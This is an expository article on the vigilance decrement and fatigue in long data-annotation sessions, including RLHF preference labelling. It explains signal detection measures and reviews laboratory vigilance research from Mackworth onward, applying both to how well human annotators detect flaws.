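# Vigilance Decrement and Fatigue in Long Annotation Sessions

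## Annotation sessions and how flaw detection is measured

Data annotation is the work of labeling text, images or AI outputs so that developers can train a model or check how well it performs. Much of this work consists of looking for errors, and often most of the items contain none. Psychologists have studied people in a similar position since 1943, when Norman Mackworth began to investigate why radar operators of the British Air Force missed German submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection as monitoring continues. Most of the evidence for it comes from laboratory tasks that look little like annotation, so separate evidence is needed on whether people who judge text or chatbot answers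 for hours also begin to miss more errors.

### The working day

An annotator works through a queue of items and records a judgement on each. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They pick a task from a dashboard, read the user's prompt, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and critique a set of model-generated answers. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, reviewers see four answers, note at least three points on which they meet or miss the intended behaviour, score each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), and justify the choice in writing. Some queues mix formats. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of two ways to grade professional work, experts alternated between scoring against a rubric and comparing two pieces of work, and could skip tasks outside their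 field.

The event rate, or number of items per minute, varies widely between projects. Image labellers in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) needed 2.6 to 3.0 seconds per picture, a rate of at least 20 a minute. For *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of how well models understand social norms, annotators took a median of 76 seconds to watch a video clip and choose the best of several candidate judgements. A question in *MRMR* (2025), a set of expert-level search problems, took ten minutes on average, and the organisers recommended doing at most ten a day. A laboratory vigilance task, with a signal every few minutes among hundreds of identical events, is more like the image labelling than the expert questions.

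Annotators are paid by the item, by the batch or by the hour. *EgoNormia* paid $0.40 per annotation. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) paid $5 for 40 comparisons, which were expected to take at most half an hour, and *MRMR* paid a base rate of $7 an hour, adjusted by about 10% for quality. Rates for judging chatbot answers vary much more. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reported that one platform advertised up to $180 an hour to doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. When pay is by the item, an annotator who reads every answer to the end earns less per hour than one who skims. Hourly pay does not remove the pressure to work fast if the client also sets a time per task. A freelancer in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* said that her client cut the time per task sharply and withheld pay for tasks that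 ran over. Hers is a single anonymous account, but it is consistent with AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of the respondents who had an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short for accurate work. The organisers, a union and an advocacy group, recruited through social media and worker networks, so the sample is not representative.

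A session is a continuous spell of work between two breaks. *BanglaMemeX* (2026) had annotators label Bangla memes for humour, sarcasm and offensiveness over three months. It enforced a break of 10 to 15 minutes after every 45 to 50 minutes of work, with an on-screen timer as a reminder. Few projects publish rules this exact. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) mentions only eight-hour weekdays and free weekends. Among the American workers in the survey, 66% spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks to appear. Because this waiting may or may not work as rest, time on task, meaning how long or over how many items a person has worked since the last break, is hard to reconstruct from a timesheet.

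### Preference labels and the flaws behind them

Much of the annotation work on chatbots produces preference labels, which record which of two model answers an annotator judged better. Developers train a reward model on these labels, then use its scores to train the chatbot further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this method, distinguishes rankings, which order several answers to the same prompt, from ratings, which score a single answer. Developers commonly train on rankings. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale, which some early projects used, does not allow ties.

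Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 such comparisons from over 6,400 annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and gave a reason in 10 to 50 words. They could also declare both answers invalid. They could search the web to check a claim but could not use language models. The average item had about 2,600 characters of conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each, so an annotator had to read some 6,000 characters per label, roughly a thousand words of English, before any checking.

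Those thousand words may contain a flaw that the annotator should notice, such as a false claim, a bug in a piece of code, or a summary sentence that the source does not support. Google's contractors looked for unsupported sentences when they worked on Bard, the company's earlier chatbot. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, they received a question, the answer, and a few sentences from it with their sources, and sometimes had as little as three minutes for the task. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used a list of ten error types, including factual errors, contradictions and inconsistencies. Annotators who had checked answers against the list gave overall quality scores that followed the listed errors more closely than the scores of annotators who had not seen it, so what people notice depends in part on what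 they have been told to look for.

A preference label does not record whether the annotator noticed any flaws. According to the textbook, the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If both answers give the same wrong date, an annotator who spots the error and one who misses it may well choose the same answer, and the data will not show the difference. To find out what annotators miss, a project has to ask about flaws separately or mix in planted items with known answers.

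### Four meanings of fatigue

Annotation projects use the word "fatigue" loosely for several things that need different measurements. The vigilance decrement is a drop in the share of flawed items an annotator flags as time on task grows. Tiredness is a state of the person, caused by long work or a short night, and it may lead to a decrement. Hemmerich and colleagues attribute the decrement to a loss of continuous focus on the thing to be detected, and they treat arousal and alertness, the general readiness to react, as separate processes that influence it. Missed flaws are therefore not a reliable sign of tiredness, because a rested annotator may miss one twenty minutes into the morning and a tired one may keep up detection by reading more slowly.

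*BanglaMemeX* set a soft limit of 40 to 50 memes a day because annotators reported in a trial phase that beyond it their attention declined and fine distinctions became harder. These self-reports are a sensible basis for a humane rule, but they do not show how many labels were wrong after the fiftieth meme, or whether the first ten were any better.

An item's place in the queue can also affect its label, even when the annotator overlooks nothing. Position effects depend on how late in the session the item comes. Carry-over effects come from the items just before it, as when a mediocre answer looks good after three bad ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists order effects and shifting reference points among the things that distort ratings of model answers, and suggests randomising the order of items to estimate the size of these effects.

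Drift, finally, is a gradual change in how an annotator applies the labels over a campaign, meaning all the sessions of one project. According to the textbook, a typical contract for preference data runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and it is an open question whether repetitive labelling shifts people's preferences. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) recommends rankings over absolute scores because a person's standards vary over time. Drift is difficult to isolate because the buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks adjusting the task, so some of the change in the labels is deliberate.

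Published data seldom let researchers tell these effects apart. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) observe that preference datasets often include timestamps but usually lack records of time on task, breaks and workload. They hypothesize that sustained strain shifts what annotators prefer and offer a plan for testing this, but present no supporting data.

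### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. It is mainly used to separate a person's readiness to report a signal from their ability to tell two kinds of items apart. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study in which judges had to tell AI answers from human ones, cites Green and Swets (1966) for this separation. In annotation, the flaw is the signal, and every judgement falls into one of four categories.

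| | Annotator flags the item | Annotator passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Item contains a flaw | hit | miss |
| Item is sound | false alarm | correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed items that the annotator flags. Medical researchers call it sensitivity, but other authors use that word for d′, defined below. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the annotator wrongly flags. Each rate is calculated from only one kind of item, so changing the proportion of flawed items in the queue does not by itself change either rate.

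The theory assumes that every item gives the annotator some impression of wrongness, strong or weak. Sound items mostly give weak impressions, but a few look suspicious; flawed items mostly give stronger ones, but a few look fine. If one plots how often each strength occurs, the result is two overlapping bell curves, and the annotator flags whatever exceeds some cut-off. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between them. Nobody can observe the curves, but the two rates are enough to calculate both numbers:

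d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the area lies below the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1. Proportions under one half give negative values.

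For a reviewer who flags 80% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and c is −½(0.84 − 1.28), or about 0.22. The curves give the same value of c. If the sound answers centre on 0 and the flawed ones on 2.12, a cut-off that only 10% of the sound answers exceed lies at 1.28, which is 0.22 above the midpoint of 1.06. A positive c means that the reviewer needs more evidence before flagging than a neutral observer would, and a negative c means that the reviewer needs less. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer flags sound and flawed items equally often.

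If the hit rate is 53%, that figure alone does not show what has happened, as the table shows. Reviewer A in the table is the reviewer just described.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy if 2% of items are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 89.8% |
| B | 53% | 2% | 2.13 | 0.99 | 97.1% |
| C | 53% | 10% | 1.36 | 0.60 | 89.3% |

Reviewer B tells flawed from sound answers as well as A does, but flags only what looks blatantly wrong. Reviewer C misses as many flaws as B and flags as many sound answers as A, so C's discrimination is worse. B might catch more flaws if the employer stopped penalising unnecessary flags. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that in experiments with people, changing the payoffs shifts the criterion but not the ability to discriminate. C would instead need training, an easier display or more time. Hemmerich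 and colleagues criticise vigilance research for relying too much on hit rates and reaction times, which don't show whether discrimination or the criterion has changed with time on task.

The formulas assume that both bell curves are equally wide and that the annotator attends to every item. Lapses, in which the annotator answers without attending to the item, break the second assumption, and frequent lapses will look like poorer discrimination. The formulas also fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is infinite at those values. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies the usual remedy, a log-linear correction, which adds half a case to the count of flags and one to the number of items. A reviewer who catches all 20 of 20 flaws then has a hit rate of 20.5/21, or about 98%.

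Comparisons need one more step because the annotator chooses between two answers instead of flagging flaws. *Beyond pass or fail* treated the judge's target as the signal when it appeared in first position. A project could do the same with planted pairs in which exactly one answer contains a flaw. The criterion would then measure bias towards one position.

### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is a poor measure of flaw detection when prevalence is low (few items contain a flaw), though managers ask for it first. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are flawed. Reviewer A catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 98 sound answers, for an accuracy of 89.8%. A reviewer who passes everything without reading it scores 98%. Reviewer B misses about nine flaws to A's four but scores 97.1%, so a project that tracked only accuracy would mistake a shift from A's habits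 to B's for an improvement. If A's performance declined to C's over an afternoon, accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point, which no one would notice.

Low prevalence also makes the hit rate hard to estimate. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 flaws has a measured hit rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. To detect a modest difference between the first and third hours, a study needs several hundred items known to be flawed, which ordinary projects do not have.

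What projects do have is several annotators per item. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) names two ways to validate labels: agreement between annotators, and agreement with "gold" labels from the designers. The first is cheaper because it needs no right answer. The usual statistic is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

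Correcting for chance agreement matters most when flaws are rare. Two annotators who each flag a random 2% of items will agree on about 96% of all items, but their kappa will be about 0. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa handles more than two. *BanglaMemeX*, which used three annotators, reports Fleiss' kappa between 0.60 and 0.81 across its categories. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Before calculating it, they kept only the three labels per item that agreed most and dropped items where even those three diverged widely. They credit the high value to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

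Even a genuine kappa of 1 shows only consistency. If two annotators flag the same 10 of 20 flawed answers and pass everything else, they agree perfectly but both miss half of the flawed answers. This can plausibly happen because annotators on one project share the instructions, the time limit and often the session length, and subtle flaws are hard for all of them to spot. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about strain, arguing that checks based on agreement will not remove the error if shared conditions push all raters in one direction.

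## How detection falls during a long watch

Mackworth began his research because radar operators were missing submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, where they watched their screens for the small blip of a U-boat. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews, reports that the operators had extensive training and obvious reasons to try hard, yet missed more and more blips as the flight went on. Mackworth wanted to find the best length for their shifts. A laboratory test could help because the experimenter knows how many signals there were, which nobody on a patrol does.

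### Mackworth's clock test

In the test Mackworth published in 1948, observers watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock. It advanced the same distance every second but occasionally skipped a step, and observers had to report each skip. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives the rate as about 12 skips per half-hour, while Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives it as 12 in 20 minutes. By either count, no more than 1% of the pointer's movements were skips. Some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a 30-minute break.

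Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and declined more gradually over the rest of the two-hour watch. Some later experiments found larger losses. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reprints curves that Jerison and Pickett (1963) compared from three laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from about 72% and 67% to a little above 50% in the other two.

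Most of the loss in detection comes early in a watch. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that the decline was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. In 1974 he estimated that it took 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. In especially demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes. If annotators followed the same course, those on *BanglaMemeX*, who worked for 45 to 50 minutes between breaks, would do the last part of every session at their lowest level. A project that compared the first hour with the second would also find little difference, because most of the decline would happen within the first hour.

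Teichner was less sure of the curve than most later writers. Many experimenters had averaged detection over blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline, and few had measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began. He argued that without that starting level, nobody can separate the effect of the watch from the difficulty of the signal. He called the decrement "more presumed than established", although his own pooled data showed one.

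Mackworth also tested ways to keep observers alert. Observers who rested for half an hour after the first half-hour recovered completely. Another group watched the clock for two hours while waiting for a telephone call, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Shalev reports that waiting for the call lowered detection overall but that the message produced a sharp improvement. *The vigilance decrement* groups the call with the rest break, as an interruption that could reduce or remove the fall, and states that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. Because the call both interrupted the task and encouraged the observers, it is unclear from this condition whether the interruption or the encouragement helped. Another condition gives some support to the interruption explanation. Those observers also watched a display on which an aircraft entered a supposed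 danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but they did no better. Feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement.

### What makes the fall larger

The rate at which events arrive strongly affects detection. If a light flashes every 12 seconds and a few flashes are slightly brighter than the rest, observers catch more of the bright ones, and their detection falls less over time, than if it flashes every two seconds. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection was still worse at the faster rate when several experimenters raised the number of signals in proportion to the number of events, so the effect isn't only due to signals making up a smaller share of events.

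Regular timing also helps observers, because they can look away between events and look back in time for the next one. Scerbo and colleagues removed this opportunity by presenting events at irregular intervals, and performance suffered.

People detect weak signals less often and less steadily than strong ones. In an experiment by Corcoran and colleagues, people listened for signals among pulses of sound, and the experimenters turned up the volume halfway through the session. Detection improved and stayed better until the end. Longer signals are also easier to detect, though the gain shrinks as duration increases and stops at about four seconds. Broadbent, a British psychologist who reviewed the field in 1971, concluded that detection does not decline when the signal stays present. *The Watching*, a short review by Gawron (2019), also lists brief and weak signals among the conditions in which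 detection falls most, but cites no studies for the list.

The last of these features is what the observer must compare the item with. Suppose someone has to report any grey square darker than a standard. Psychologists call the task simultaneous if the standard appears next to each square, and successive if the observer saw it only at the start and has to compare each square with a memory. Davies and Parasuraman, who proposed this classification, held that successive tasks demand more mental effort. Consistent with this, fast events, irregular timing and uncertainty about where a signal will appear impair performance more in successive tasks.

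### Parasuraman's experiments

In 1979 Raja Parasuraman classified existing studies to find which tasks reduce discrimination (d′) and don't only make the criterion stricter. He sorted them by sense (sight or hearing), number of sources to monitor, event rate and whether the task was simultaneous or successive. Discrimination fell only in tasks that were both successive and fast, with the boundary for "fast" at 24 events a minute. Some tasks of this kind showed no loss.

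He then tested the pattern with sounds. *The vigilance decrement* describes four groups who, after practice, each worked through three 15-minute blocks. Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice a minute at the fast one, so about one sound in 15 was a signal in every group. Listeners rated their confidence on a four-point scale for every sound. These ratings let the experimenter work out how each person would have done with a lenient cut-off and with a strict one, and so estimate discrimination separately from the criterion.

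| Task | Ordinary sound | Signal | d′ at 15 sounds a minute | d′ at 30 sounds a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Burst of noise | The same burst with a tone inside it | Stable | Stable |
| Successive | Tone | The same tone, slightly louder | Stable | Fell |

The hit rate and the false alarm rate both fell over the 45 minutes in all four groups, which suggests that listeners adopted a stricter criterion. Only the group that heard sounds at the fast rate and had to remember the normal loudness also became worse at telling the two kinds of sound apart.

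In the simultaneous task with sounds, the signal was a tone hidden in noise, so d′ might have stayed stable because of the noise rather than because observers had nothing to remember. Parasuraman's second experiment used pairs of lights. In the successive version, the signal was a slight dimming of both lights at once, which observers could notice only by remembering the usual brightness. In one simultaneous version, only one light dimmed, so observers could compare it with the other. In another, a small circle appeared in the middle of one light. Observers now pressed a key only when they saw a signal. They detected fewer signals over time in all three versions, but d′ fell only when both lights dimmed. Because neither simultaneous version hid the signal in noise, this result favours the memory explanation.

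### The meta-analysis of 1995

In 1995, See and colleagues tested the classification on a much larger body of evidence. They used 42 studies of adults, published in English between 1980 and 1992, which contained 138 experimental conditions with a measure of discrimination. For each condition, they subtracted discrimination in the last period of the watch from discrimination in the first and divided the difference by the square root of the error term for the effect of time. *The vigilance decrement* gives a mean effect of 0.73 and a median of 0.55. The median better describes a typical condition because one outlier had an effect of about 5.

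Discrimination declined in the great majority of conditions, well beyond the fast successive tasks to which Parasuraman had limited the decline. The effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.75, as large as the mean. They were scaled by a kind of error term that usually leaves out stable differences between people, which tends to make effects look larger than the more familiar ones based on the spread of scores between individuals. The mean therefore can't be converted into a number of missed signals. The 138 conditions are also not independent, because each study contributed about three on average.

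See and colleagues added a distinction between sensory tasks, in which the signal is a physical change such as a brighter flash, and cognitive tasks, which use letters, digits or other symbols. In one cognitive task, observers watched a stream of blurry digits for a zero. The effect of event rate depended on both distinctions:

| | Sensory signal | Symbolic signal |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Predicted loss shrinks modestly as events speed up | Predicted loss grows from near zero to about 0.5 |
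| Successive | Predicted loss grows from near zero to about 1.0 | Predicted loss shrinks modestly as events speed up |

The largest loss of sensitivity is still predicted for successive, sensory tasks such as Parasuraman's loudness task. But a simultaneous task with symbols, for which his classification predicts no loss, also showed one at high event rates. How much sensitivity is lost remains an open question, because some researchers now regard part of the measured loss as an artefact. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, report that observers adopt a stricter criterion instead.

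### From the laboratory watch to annotation

None of these researchers tested annotators, so a comparison of the two kinds of work can yield predictions but no findings.

Mackworth's pointer moved every second even when the observer looked away, so someone who daydreamed for a moment could miss a signal. An annotator usually gets the next item only after submitting the last one. Scerbo's experiments suggest that this helps, because people did worse once they couldn't tell when it was safe to look away. Detection should therefore fall less in annotation than in Mackworth's task, because annotators control the pace. A time limit, like the three minutes that Google's contractors sometimes had, removes some of this advantage.

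The event rate in annotation is also mostly low. Annotators judging video clips for *EgoNormia* handled fewer than one clip a minute, while the slowest rate in the analysis by See and colleagues was five events a minute. The image labellers, at 20 to 23 pictures a minute, worked just under Parasuraman's boundary. For long texts, though, it is unclear what counts as an event. If each sentence of a chatbot's answer could be false, someone reading 250 words a minute passes about a dozen possible signals a minute, close to Parasuraman's slow condition. Counted that way, the time per item understates how fast the work is.

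Many annotation queues also change pace, which few watches do. Krulewitz and colleagues moved some observers from a slow event rate to a fast one partway through the watch, and these observers detected far fewer signals than others who worked at the fast rate throughout. An annotator who switches from long answers to quick image labels, or who gets a rush of work after an hour's wait, may have the same problem.

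The best reason to expect a smaller fall in annotation is that the signal lasts longer. Mackworth's skip was over in a moment, while a false sentence stays on the screen until the annotator moves on, and Broadbent found no decrement for signals that last. But the extra time helps only annotators who look at the sentence long enough or come back to it. Someone who skims an answer once may look at the false sentence for only a second or two, which makes it almost as brief as Mackworth's skip.

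Flaws in model answers are often weak signals, so detection should fall more during a session. A wrong date looks like a right one, and an annotator notices it only by knowing the right date or stopping to check. An annotator who does neither will miss the error in the first minute as well as in the third hour, so the data will show no decline. A decrement is most likely for flaws that a fresh annotator catches with some effort, such as an inconsistency between two paragraphs.

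Annotation tasks differ in their memory demands. Checking a summary sentence against a short source shown beside it is roughly a simultaneous task. Applying a long guideline from memory, or comparing an answer with one's own medical knowledge, is a successive one. Parasuraman's results predict a loss of discrimination only when successive work is also fast, so the annotators most at risk are those who sort images quickly by a remembered definition. For slower work, his results predict a stricter criterion. Memory demands may also add to fatigue. Warm and colleagues had people work three consecutive 12-hour days, with four one-hour watches a day between spells of data entry. The participants grew more drowsy and strained over the days, most of all with a successive watch and a heavy load of data entry.

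Annotators mostly judge meaningful material, and the evidence on whether that protects them from a decline in detection is mixed. Adams and colleagues asked people to monitor complex displays with 6 to 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal, and found little or no decrement over several hours, although the observers missed many signals throughout. But when Jerison had observers monitor three displays at once, their detection began to fall from the first signal. Teichner excluded complex tasks from his analysis but thought them less prone to decrement, and Gawron lists simple signals among those with the steepest fall. Even with a lifelike scene to watch, soldiers became slower to detect pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops during three hours of simulated sentry duty. On balance, these studies are weak evidence that detection falls less with varied and interesting texts. They provide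 little evidence about an annotator who reads the hundredth answer to the same kind of prompt.

Laboratory observers usually took part in one or two sessions after a short practice run, whereas annotators may do the same job for weeks. Teichner cites two studies, one of them his own, in which practice greatly reduced the share of missed signals. But he also suspected, from his own experience as a subject, that motivation fell with each additional session. If both are true, annotators would miss fewer flaws as they learn the task, then more as they lose motivation.

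Someone taking the clock test presses a button perhaps 24 times an hour, while an annotator has to record a judgement on every item. But constant responding does not necessarily keep people alert. In Parasuraman's first experiment, listeners rated every sound and still detected fewer signals as time went on. More frequent signals do not reliably prevent the fall either. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of grey images and responded to those that stayed on the screen slightly longer than the rest. Between 10% and 20% of the images were targets, a far higher share than in the clock test, but the detection rate still declined.

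## Stricter judgement, weaker discrimination and lapses of attention

The comparison of reviewers A, B and C showed that a lower hit rate can come from a stricter criterion or from weaker discrimination. Suppose reviewer A, who initially flags 80% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones, has a hit rate of 68% two hours later. If A has become stricter, false alarms fall as well, say to 5%, and d′ stays near 2.1 while the criterion rises from 0.22 to 0.59. If A's discrimination has weakened and false alarms stay at 10%, d′ drops from 2.12 to about 1.75.

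Lapses can produce the same 68% hit rate. If the reviewer passes 15% of the items without reading them and judges the other 85% as before, the hit rate is 80% of 85%, or 68%, and the false alarm rate is 10% of 85%, or 8.5%. The formula gives a d′ of about 1.84, although the reviewer discriminates as well as before on every item they read.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
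| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Stricter judgement | 68% | 5% | 2.11 | 0.59 |
| Weaker discrimination | 68% | 10% | 1.75 | 0.41 |
| 15% of items unread | 68% | 8.5% | 1.84 | 0.45 |

The reviewer had become neither stricter nor less discerning, though anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude both. More data of the same kind would hardly help, because telling a false alarm rate of 8.5% from one of 10% with the customary 80% chance of success would require almost 6,000 sound answers from each period.

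### The dispute since 1963

Psychologists disagreed about the cause as soon as they applied signal detection theory to long watches. *The vigilance decrement* traces the argument to two papers from 1963. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory tested people with sounds and lights and concluded that observers become stricter while d′ stays the same. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock whose steadily moving hand occasionally paused for a moment, and found that d′ fell. It fell even when observers had to choose which of several alternatives contained the signal, so their readiness to say "yes" could not affect the result.

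Broadbent and Gregory's first result was weaker than it looked, because the hit rate in their experiment did not decline, which left no decrement for a change in criterion to explain. In 1965 they tried again with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally a little brighter. After every flash, observers said yes or no and whether they were sure, and d′ again held steady. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that discrimination suffers only if the task needs difficult sensory adjustments. But Mackworth and Taylor had found that d′ fell in both easy and hard versions of their task, from starting values between 1 and 3, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

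The display probably mattered more. Jane Mackworth later compared the clock whose hand moves steadily with the older one whose hand jumps, and d′ fell only on the steady one. By 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had reviewed about 30 more applications of the theory to vigilance, half of them from industry. Observers consistently became stricter, and this often explained the whole decline in hits. Where d′ fell significantly, it fell by around 20%, which would take the reviewer in the example from 2.12 to about 1.70. The meta-analysis by See and colleagues then found losses of discrimination in most conditions, and for two decades many researchers treated this loss as a normal part of the decrement.

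In 1963 Jerison and Pickett had already proposed a third explanation, that observers decide from moment to moment whether to attend to the display at all. A person who looks away or daydreams responds less often, so both hits and false alarms drop. The standard formulas then give results that suggest a mixture of strictness and poor discrimination, as the bottom row of the table shows. Researchers could not test the idea properly until they could estimate lapses separately.

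### False alarm rates near zero

In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged the evidence for a loss of discrimination. In many short, easy laboratory tasks, observers make almost no false alarms even at the start. If they then become stricter, their hits can fall but their false alarms can barely fall, so the formulas give a lower value for discrimination even though it hasn't changed.

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 sound answers in the first hour and 100 in the third, and flags none of them. The log-linear correction turns each count of zero into 0.5/101, a false alarm rate of about 0.5%. If the hit rate has fallen from 80% to 60% (left uncorrected here for simplicity), d′ appears to drop from 3.42 to 2.83. But the reviewer may only have become stricter, with the true false alarm rate falling from 0.5% to 0.08% and d′ unchanged. A hundred sound answers are far too few to detect that change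 in the false alarm rate. Swets and Kristofferson recognized this problem in 1970 and advised experimenters to use weaker signals and aim for false alarm rates above 2%.

Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by making false alarms more tempting. People watched single words on a screen and responded to any that named a four-legged animal, such as "llama". *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018) copied the design exactly and describes it. Each word appeared for a fifth of a second, with a new one every 1.3 seconds, in five blocks of 100 words. Ten words in each block named four-legged animals. In the standard version, the other 90 were unrelated nouns like "phone". In the other version, ten of those 90 were lures that named animals without four legs, such as "canary" and "lobster".

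When Thomson and colleagues counted responses to all the non-signals together, both groups seemed to lose discrimination and become stricter. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the lures, where false alarms were common enough for a decline to show, the stricter criterion remained but the loss of discrimination disappeared.

Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, objected that the lures had changed the task. Observers now saw three kinds of word, so there were three discriminations to measure (signal from lure, signal from unrelated noun, lure from unrelated noun) and two cut-offs. Thomson and colleagues had tested one of those discriminations. Their analysis also left out the 80 unrelated nouns in each block, although theories that attribute the decrement to mental effort predict that this stream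 of uneventful items wears observers down. Fraulini and colleagues also distrusted a 12-minute task done online without supervision, and pointed to the 42 studies in the meta-analysis.

Their best point is that near-zero false alarms distort the criterion as well as d′, because both are calculated from the same hit and false alarm rates. In the example above, the measured criterion rises from 0.87 to 1.16, while the true one rises to 1.46. A study with almost no false alarms therefore cannot prove either that observers only became stricter or that they lost discrimination, and pooling many such studies in a meta-analysis does not remove the error they share. Fraulini and colleagues accepted that low false alarm rates are a real limitation and that criterion shifts occur, and concluded only that it was premature to rule out a loss of discrimination.

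Claypoole and colleagues, from the same research group, then repeated the word experiment in a laboratory with 130 students, 67 in the standard version and 63 in the version with lures. They reproduced the original pattern with corrected measures, which replace the general false alarm rate with the rate for lures, but not with the traditional ones. The lures also lowered the hit rate, which suggests that they did more than provide opportunities for false alarms. The laboratory setting answers the complaint about online testing, but the objection about three kinds of word still applies because the replication used the same words.

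The choice of measure causes problems even when false alarms are plentiful. Many vigilance researchers have used A′, an index of discrimination that runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect) and was supposed to need no assumptions about bell curves. *The vigilance decrement* reviews simulations by McCarley and colleagues showing that A′ falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, at any level of true discrimination. For the stricter reviewer in the first table, A′ falls from 0.913 to 0.897 although d′ is practically unchanged. Two published studies of a computerised attention test, the ANTI-Vea, reported falls from 0.926 to 0.905 and from 0.905 to 0.886, only slightly larger than the fall that stricter judgement alone produces in the example.

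### The psychometric curve

A hit rate and a false alarm rate are two numbers, which cannot pin down discrimination, criterion and lapses at once. Researchers can get around this by presenting signals of many strengths and recording how often people say "yes" to each. Plotted against strength, the answers usually form an S-shaped curve:

P(yes) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)Φ((x − μ)/σ)

Here x is the strength of the signal, such as how far a figure in a summary departs from the source. Φ is the inverse of z and gives the proportion of the standard normal distribution that lies below a given point. The other four symbols each describe one feature of the curve.

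μ is its horizontal position, the strength at which an attentive person says "yes" half the time. A stricter person has a higher μ, so the whole curve moves to the right. σ is the amount of random error in the person's impressions. As it grows, the curve becomes flatter, because the person now treats weak and strong signals more alike; this is a loss of discrimination.

γ and λ set the bottom and top of the curve. A person who attended to everything would almost never say "yes" to nothing at all and almost always say "yes" to a blatant signal, so errors at these extremes point to lapses. If someone lapses on 10% of items and guesses "yes" on 30% of those, γ is 3% and λ is 7%. In the example, where the reviewer passes every unread item, γ is 0 and λ is 15%.

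The reviewer's numbers show why graded signals help. Let a sound answer have strength 0, an ordinary flaw 2.12 and a blatant flaw 4:

| | Flags a sound answer | Flags an ordinary flaw | Flags a blatant flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 99.7% |
| Stricter judgement | 5% | 68% | 99% |
| Weaker discrimination | 10% | 68% | 98% |
| 15% of items unread | 8.5% | 68% | 85% |

The hit rate for ordinary flaws is the same in the last three rows, but only the reviewer who skips items misses many blatant ones.

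### Studies that fit the curve

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the psychometric curves of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual task. They found evidence that observers became stricter, discriminated less well and lapsed more often.

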